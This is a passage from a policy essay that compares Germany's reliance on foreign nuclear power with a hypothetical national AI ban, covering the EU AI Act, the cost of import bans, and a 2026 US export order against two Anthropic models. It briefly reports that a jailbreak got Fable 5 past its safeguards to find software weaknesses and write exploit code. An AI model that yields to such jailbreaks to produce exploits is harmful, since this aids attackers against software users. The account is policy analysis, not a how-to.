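These prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments began with a Commission proposal in November 2025, which aimed mainly to give companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. It proposed postponing those rules from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The proposal left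 the eight prohibitions unchanged, but in the negotiations that followed, Parliament and the member states both wanted to add a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent.

Article 5 is partly a use ban. An employer in Munich may not use software that reads workers' emotions, even if a foreign company runs it on servers in Singapore. Authorities can fine the employer if the provider is out of reach. They are less likely to succeed against a criminal abroad who has no business in the EU.

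The Act, however, forbids practices rather than classes of models. A general-purpose model stays legal even if someone could use it to score citizens. A ban on all models above a certain capability, for example, would need new legislation, most likely from the EU. The AI Act guarantees free movement for AI systems within the single market, and its preamble states that member countries may not restrict their development, sale or use unless the Act expressly allows it. Germany has some freedom to protect workers further or to limit live face recognition, but it could not simply refuse a lawful AI service from France, much as it could not simply refuse French electricity.

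A country outside the EU would face World Trade Organization rules instead. In 2005 the WTO's appeals body accepted that the United States could restrict foreign online gambling to protect public morals, but faulted it because US law might let American companies take online bets on horse races. By the same reasoning, a country that has banned an AI service at home has a stronger case for refusing it from abroad. John made much the same argument about Austria's reactors.

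### Finding a banned model

An import ban works only if inspectors can identify the banned product. They can't tell how imported electricity was generated, so Austria listed whole countries and later turned to certificates. A government could use an AI provider's records to ban one model without blocking the foreign company's other services.

A certificate of origin that companies could trade separately from the service would be useless for enforcing an AI ban. If a hospital used a banned diagnostic model and covered it with a certificate from an approved one, patients would still be exposed to the banned model's mistakes, whereas a mislabelled kilowatt-hour misleads the customer but injures no one. Proof of origin for AI would have to stay attached to each service, and auditors would need access to the provider's logs.

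Middlemen could cause the same problem for an AI ban that Latvia's purchases caused for Lithuania. A company in a third country could buy access to a banned model and resell its answers under its own brand. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them, but it doesn't generally require those companies to tell the public which model they use. Investigators could send test questions and compare the style of the answers with the banned model's, but this would be less reliable if the reseller rewrote the answers or used them to train its own model. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a model trained this way still counted as the banned model, which is not obvious.

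Blocking access to foreign AI is also harder than reducing electricity imports through an interconnector. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in spring 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. Some got around this with virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country. Large companies and public bodies are less likely to risk evading a ban, so it can reduce use considerably without ending it.

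### What closing access would cost

Critics argue that import restrictions would do users more harm than good. Mikołaj Barczentewicz made this case against strict versions of the EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American think tank. ICLE's *Build AI, Don't Block Access* argues that the gap between the best AI systems and the next-best alternatives is widening, so Europeans would lose more if they had to use a substitute. In *Build, don't block*, Barczentewicz adds that a strict act would put most of its costs on European users and probably would not achieve its implied aim of placing European data beyond the reach of foreign law.

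In its July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the Commission concedes part of the premise, that companies develop the most advanced AI mainly outside the EU, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*. But the cloud rules in the proposed act address different problems than a safety ban would. The Centre for European Reform says they target two risks, a foreign "kill switch" and foreign authorities' access to data. Barczentewicz therefore gives good evidence of what users would lose, but doesn't weigh that loss against fraud or other harm from the AI itself.

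Whether an import ban does more good than harm depends on who would obey it. In the earlier invented example, foreign providers supplied 90 units after the domestic ban. Suppose 80 of these are ordinary use, worth €1 million each to the users, and 10 are fraud that costs the victims €10 million each. An import ban would stop most of the ordinary use, because companies obey the law, but little of the fraud.

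| | Ordinary use | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Before the import ban | 80 units | 10 units |
| Share the ban stops | 90% | 20% |
| Amount the ban stops | 72 units | 2 units |
| Effect | €72 million of benefit lost | €20 million of harm avoided |

The import ban costs €52 million more than it saves, even though the fraud did more harm than all the ordinary use did good. The ban would have to stop 72% of the fraud to break even. A ban on voice cloning alone might do better. If voice cloning made up all of the fraud but only 4 units of ordinary use, the ban would cost users €3.6 million and save €20 million at the same rates of obedience.

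This favours the approach of Article 5, which bans specific harmful practices and leaves most AI services available. IMD, a Swiss business school, recommends a similar approach to security, with the same standards for every supplier regardless of country. Such rules would not satisfy everyone who wants a ban. For a bookkeeper who fears for her job, ordinary uses of AI are harmful, and a narrow ban would still allow nearly all of them. A broad import ban would protect her better, but it would raise costs for her employer and its customers.

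## What a country gives up when it relies on foreign supply

A country that bans production but keeps importing, as Germany does, avoids the drawbacks of an import ban but depends on foreign suppliers. It may lose some security of supply, some authority over safety rules and the ability to reverse the ban. Germany's supply is still fairly secure because it could generate most of the electricity it imports, at a higher price, but it has almost no prospect of restarting its old reactors. A country that imported a class of AI it had banned producing at home would have a less secure supply than Germany, as an American order showed in June 2026. It could have more authority over safety than Germany has over foreign reactors, at least if it belonged to a large market such as the EU.

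### Price peaks and cheap imports

For one hour on 12 December 2024, wholesale electricity in Germany cost €936.28 per megawatt-hour, about twelve times that year's average. The highest price of 2025 was €583.40, between 5pm and 6pm on 20 January. That price reflected forecasts that demand for the hour would be 69.7 gigawatt-hours and that wind and solar plants would supply only 3.4, according to SMARD's *The electricity market in 2025* (2026), a review on the federal regulator's data platform. The regulator and the federal cartel office investigated the 2024 peaks and found no evidence that companies had abused the market.

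The last three reactors had a combined capacity of about 4 GW, so in that January hour they could have supplied more power than all of Germany's wind and solar plants were forecast to produce, and they would have lowered the price. But such hours are rare. The price exceeded €300 in 41 hours of 2024 and 40 hours of 2025, less than half a percent of each year.

Chancellor Friedrich Merz drew a broader conclusion in a speech in Dessau in January 2026, calling the phase-out a serious strategic mistake and saying that "we simply don't have enough energy generation capacity", according to Foro Nuclear's *Germany's Chancellor Merz says the nuclear phaseout was a "huge mistake"* (2026). If a lack of power plants were the main reason for the imports, Germany would buy from its neighbours at any price, but the trade figures for 2025 show a different pattern.

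| Country | Average wholesale price, 2025 (per MWh) | Germany's net imports from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden (southernmost zone) | €60.43 | 2.4 TWh |
| France | €61.07 | 11.2 TWh |
| Norway (southern zone) | €65.40 | 7.0 TWh |
| Denmark (two zones) | €81.10 and €82.49 | 12.3 TWh |
| Belgium | €82.57 | 2.9 TWh |
| Netherlands | €86.81 | 8.4 TWh |
| **Germany** | **€89.32** | |
| Czech Republic | €96.83 | −4.2 TWh |
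| Austria | €98.94 | −12.3 TWh |
| Switzerland | €101.69 | 0.9 TWh |
| Poland | €104.29 | −3.4 TWh |

Germany was a net importer of electricity from every neighbour with lower prices and a net exporter to all those with higher prices, except Switzerland. So for most of the year it imports to save money, and losing those imports would mean higher bills and more pollution from coal plants.

But annual averages are a poor guide to the worst winter evenings. If enough plants were out of service on a dark, windless evening, Germany would need either imports or its reserve plants. Merz's remark is fair for those hours but misleading about the imports in general.

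### Swedish and Norwegian objections

Exports raise electricity prices in the exporting zone, as in the earlier example with two zones. Many Swedes and Norwegians object to power cables to the continent for this reason.

In June 2024 the Swedish government refused a licence for a new cable to Germany, and the state grid operator gave up the project, according to Svenska kraftnät's *Hansa PowerBridge*. Ebba Busch, the energy minister at the time, said that southern Sweden already produced less electricity than it needed and that the cable would raise prices there. Balkan Green Energy News reports that her government also objected to Germany's single bidding zone. Germany has much of its wind power in the north and many of its factories in the south, with too few power lines between them. Because the whole country has one price, northern Germany can import Swedish electricity even when its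 own wind farms produce more than the lines can carry south.

EWI, an energy research institute in Cologne, found that splitting the German electricity price zone would greatly reduce the price rise in Sweden. Consumers in both countries would then gain from the cable. Germany has refused to split the zone for fear of higher prices, so it lost this cable partly because of its own market rules.

Sweden's next dispute was with the EU, over a proposed law that would have restricted how governments could use the money grid operators earn when lines between zones are full. In March 2026 Busch threatened to halt new and upgraded cables to the continent. In May the government told Svenska kraftnät to exclude the renewal of the Konti-Skan link to Denmark from its 2027 to 2029 investment plan, according to the Government of Sweden's *Government moves forward with assignment on international power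 cables* (2026). The two sides settled in June. Nummelin's *Busch* (2026) reports that the deal could let Sweden spend the money on new nuclear plants. Sweden has, however, renewed its older links to Denmark across the Öresund strait, as Svenska kraftnät's *Nya Öresundskablarna i drift* records.

In Norway the dispute is about whether to replace Skagerrak 1 and 2, two cables to Denmark that date from 1976 and 1977 and provide about 500 of the 1,700 MW of capacity between the two countries. They matter to Germany because Denmark passes on Norwegian electricity. During the price peak of December 2024, Norway's energy minister, Terje Aasland, said the country would not replace them if its grid operator, Statnett, found that they harmed the national power system, according to Argus' *Norway's 500MW cables at risk if price link proved* (2024). The governing Labour Party then promised in its election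 campaign not to replace them.

One of the two cables broke down in 2026. Statnett and its Danish counterpart decided to repair it for 130 to 160 million kroner, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Danmarkskabel skal repareres for 130 millioner kroner* (2026). It was carrying electricity again by late September. Writing for an engineers' union, Klementsen (2026) complains in *Regjeringen setter den norske energisikkerheten på spill* that Statnett recommends renewing both cables but Aasland wants no new foreign cables in this parliamentary term. In parliament on 26 November, the leader of the Centre Party asked whether the government had told Denmark that the cables would be taken out of service. The foreign minister left the answer to Aasland, according to Tálos (2026) in *Eide berømmet Senterpartiet for avgjørende rolle om utenlandskablene*.

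Norway also has a direct cable to Germany, NordLink. Four opposition parties want to renegotiate the agreement behind it and let Statnett cut exports when the main reservoirs are below their median level. According to Stortinget's *Innst. 374 S (2025–2026)* (2026), a parliamentary committee's report from May, the parties blame the newer cables for bringing high continental prices to Norway, and three of them point to 2022, when electricity in the south averaged 2 kroner per kilowatt-hour. The committee's majority recommended rejecting the proposals.

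Aasland had given the same advice in the Energidepartementet's *Statsrådens vurdering av Dokument 8:235 S (2025-2026) om kontroll over krafteksporten* (2026). He wrote that the agreements give Norway no right to renegotiate just because it wants lower prices. Stopping exports would probably also reduce Norway's access to imports, which it needs when little rain falls. He added that the authorities may limit the flow through the cables if there is a real danger of an electricity shortage.

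Neither country has cut off an existing line to Germany. Their objections limit how much more Germany can import, and Norway's exception for shortages could apply in the same cold, dry winter when Germany needs electricity most. But an exporting country that may need to import through the same cable next year has a strong reason to keep it open.

### The American order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of a new AI model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, which could use it to defend software against attacks.

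Three days later, at 5:21pm Eastern time, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

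The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 find several software weaknesses and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the weakness. Anthropic repeated the tests and found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses.

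The company complied but objected. It did not think a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and wrote that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that, by several accounts, the order was the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than at chips. According to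 DW, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

A European company that relied on Fable 5 lost access overnight because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Electricity buyers have better legal protection than Anthropic's foreign customers, who had no treaty against export restrictions. EU law generally forbids member states to restrict exports to one another, and Norway has accepted similar rules.

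The substitutes also differ. When a cable fails, another power plant supplies the same electricity at a higher price, whereas Anthropic's customers had to switch to a weaker model or a competitor's. If their own country had banned this class of AI, no domestic company could have offered a replacement. A government could prepare for this by keeping an open-weight model and some servers in reserve, much as Germany holds some fossil plants outside the market for emergencies. The ban would need an exception for the reserve, and engineers would have to run the model regularly to check that it worked.

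### The comparison with ordinary software

Europeans have depended on American software for decades without much trouble. *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, an essay Grimm and a colleague wrote just after the June order, argues that AI is no different in kind. The United States has no more control over AI models than over office programs, search engines or maps, which have served European users well.

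Grimm interprets the order as a clumsy way of shutting the model down for everyone, using export controls because they were the easiest tool available. He expects later restrictions to be narrower. He also thinks buying more American AI would make Europe safer, because American companies would lobby against losing such a large market, as the chip maker Nvidia lobbies for permission to sell to China. He believes countries have usually grown rich by adopting foreign technology, and contrasts South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore with Latin American countries that tried to replace imports with their own products.

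He is probably right that a permanent cut-off is unlikely. The June order lasted less than three weeks, and the company that lost sales worked hard to end it. But narrower restrictions could be worse for foreigners. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. With such controls, a second order could cut off foreigners while Americans kept access.

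That would hurt because, as Grimm writes, a slightly better model can bring much larger rewards in law, finance and any other field where firms compete. He also writes that going back from Fable 5 to its predecessor was painful. Everyone lost the model at the same time in June, so no Munich law firm lost a client to a New York firm that still had it. Firms rarely lose clients because their office software is a version behind. The comparison with ordinary software is therefore a better guide to how likely a cut-off is than to how much damage it would do.

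### Germany's say over foreign reactors

All the nuclear electricity that Germans use now comes from foreign reactors, which German inspectors cannot order to shut down. The inspectors had that power over the German reactors that used to supply most of it.

The safety directive of Euratom, the European nuclear community, requires every member state to have an independent regulator and to review each reactor's safety at least every ten years. At least every six years, experts from other member states examine how each country handles a chosen safety problem, such as ageing equipment or fire. The country where the reactor stands still decides whether it may run.

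The Euratom treaty also requires governments to send the European Commission data on planned radioactive discharges, so that it can judge whether they might contaminate another member state. The Saarland and other German plaintiffs relied on this requirement in a case against the French plant at Cattenom. In 1988 the European Court of Justice ruled that France had to supply the data before authorising the discharges, which gave the Commission time to comment. But the Commission can only give an opinion, and Cattenom is still running.

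Neighbours can also comment on environmental assessments. In 2019 the same court held that Belgium should have carried out an assessment, covering effects across the border, before it extended the lives of two reactors at Doel. Belgium's constitutional court then struck down the extension law but kept it in effect until the end of 2022 to give the government time to do the missing assessment.

Germany has joint commissions on nuclear safety with several neighbours, including France, Switzerland, the Czech Republic and Belgium. Officials use them to exchange inspection results and coordinate emergency plans, but neither country can overrule the other. In April 2016 the German environment minister, Barbara Hendricks, asked Belgium to switch off Tihange 2 and Doel 3 while experts investigated thousands of small flaws in the steel of their pressure vessels. Belgium declined, and closed Doel 3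 in 2022 and Tihange 2 in 2023, on the dates set by its own phase-out law.

Germany has these rights whether or not it buys the electricity, and it had no more power over Cattenom when it ran 17 reactors itself. But it could lose expertise over time. A German official who questions a Belgian safety report needs engineers who understand reactors, and fewer young Germans will train for a profession with no power plants at home. Government research institutes and the fuel factories at Gronau and Lingen preserve some of this knowledge.

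### An importer's say over foreign AI

The EU has powers over foreign AI that Germany lacks over foreign reactors, such as those in France. Under the AI Act, a company that offers one of the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce the model's most serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test the model, fine the company and, if necessary, have the model withdrawn from the EU market.

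Smaller markets also have some influence. After Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, both sides wanted to settle, and OpenAI gave users more information about their data and added an age check before it restored the service. A country that had closed its own AI companies would find it harder to threaten to exclude a foreign provider, because its hospitals and businesses would have fewer alternatives.

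These powers also depend on the developer selling the model. They don't give European inspectors a general right to supervise an American developer while it trains and tests a system in its laboratory. If the main fear is that a system escapes during development, the importing country is in roughly the same position as Germany with Cattenom, able to ask questions while the local authorities make the decisions.

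The June order showed how much the host government can obtain. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic says it will give American officials early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It says it will also warn officials of serious jailbreaks, give them computing power for tests and assign staff to joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

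European users will benefit from some of these safeguards, since stopping an attacker protects victims wherever they live. But Anthropic says its new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, so a programmer in Hamburg gets more refusals because of a trade-off the company agreed with the US government.

Britain's AI Security Institute was among the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The testing gave British officials early knowledge of the model but no vote on the June order. A country that banned the models could still set up such an institute if the ban exempted safety testing. Without that exemption, its officials would have to judge foreign models from the developers' own reports.

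### Restarting the German reactors

On 10 March 2026, Merz agreed with the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, that giving up nuclear power had been a strategic mistake (Environment Africa Magazine, 2026), but he then called the decision "irreversible". Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026) points out that this contradicted members of his own party. The Christian Democrats had proposed examining whether the most recently closed reactors could run again, though they had no concrete plan, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

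His ministers disagree about the phase-out. Katherina Reiche, the economy and energy minister, called it "a huge mistake" at a conference in Houston, according to World Nuclear News' *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'*. She said Germany missed the 20 GW of carbon-free power its reactors had provided. Germany's 17 reactors had that combined capacity before Fukushima, about five times that of the three that closed in 2023. Environment minister Carsten Schneider, a Social Democrat, defended the decision in the Bundesumweltministerium's *Statement by Federal Environment Minister Carsten Schneider on nuclear power* (2026). He said it had made Germany much safer, and he opposes spending public money on new reactors when wind and solar power are affordable.

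The industry association KernD says that up to six reactors could technically restart (World Nuclear News, *German nuclear association calls for restart of reactors*). A group of former plant managers also told the government that a restart was feasible and sensible (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*). If KernD means the six reactors that were still running in 2021, they could supply at most about an eighth of Germany's electricity.

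That number is probably too high by now. All the reactors are being decommissioned, and in October 2025 workers blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen, the site of one of the six. The longer dismantling continues, the more parts a restart would have to replace. The owners would also need new fuel, trained operators, an up-to-date safety review and a change in the law, and they have repeatedly said they are not interested.

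The reactors' owners have good reason to be wary of a restart. Parliament reversed its nuclear policy in 2011, so a company that spent heavily on restarting a reactor would want a guarantee against another reversal under the next government. When Merz calls the phase-out irreversible, he is referring to the lack of willing owners and of a majority in his coalition as much as to the condition of the reactors.

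The benefits of a restart would be smaller than some supporters expect. Grimm writes that it could lower Germany's electricity costs "enormously", but Glynos and Scharf estimate that even during the gas crisis, the last three reactors lowered the wholesale price by only about a tenth of the 2025 average.

### Skills and facilities that an AI ban would erode

An AI ban would be physically easier to reverse than a nuclear phase-out. A data centre that stops serving a banned model can do other work, and its owner can keep the model on a disk. If parliament repealed the ban after a year, the servers could be running the same model again within days.

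A reactor restarted after five years would produce the same electricity as before, but hardly anyone would want a five-year-old AI model if foreign companies offered much better ones. The country would have to import a newer model or train one, and its chance of catching up would depend on what else it had lost.

How much a country lost would depend on which activities it banned. If it banned serving models, it would lose the engineers who keep large models running cheaply for millions of users. The ban would also discourage new data centres, and after a repeal developers might wait years for a grid connection. A ban on training would do more lasting damage, because teams that learn from failed attempts hold much of the skill, and their members could find work abroad. Engineers who build products on foreign models would keep their skills under either ban, since imports would remain legal,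 but a ban on using models would end their work too.

Catching up with the leading AI developers is hard even with a lot of money. Grimm notes that Meta is spending $125 billion on chips in 2026, more than Germany spends on defence, and offers some researchers over $100 million, yet still trails the leaders. France and Germany started a European rival to Google in 2005, fell out, and had abandoned both resulting projects by 2013. Grimm allows that European companies could catch up if progress slowed. A country without a leading developer therefore gives up a fairly small chance of having one if it bans training.

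Investors would also remember the ban. Grimm reports that American companies already hesitate to build their largest data centres in Europe because they fear the rules will change once they have spent the money. A government that repealed an AI ban would face the same doubts as one that asked RWE to restart a reactor.

A country could pay to keep a way back open, for instance by funding a research team and a public computing centre. This is worth its yearly cost if that cost is below

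*p* × *y* × *d*

where *p* is the chance in a given year that the country will want to reverse the ban, *y* is the number of years the preparation would save, and *d* is the cost of each year of delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 5% and *y* is 3 years. If foreign AI remained available during the delay, a year without domestic supply might cost only €1 billion, and the preparation would be worth up to €150 million a year. If a foreign government had cut off access, a year might cost €10 billion, and the preparation would be worth up to €1.5 billion.

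The second case deserves more weight than its rarity suggests, because a cut-off is one of the most likely reasons a country would want to reverse the ban. Germany's debate followed this pattern. Parliament kept the last three reactors open a little longer after Russia cut gas deliveries, and Reiche regretted their loss during the war in Iran, when most of the options for reversing the phase-out were gone.
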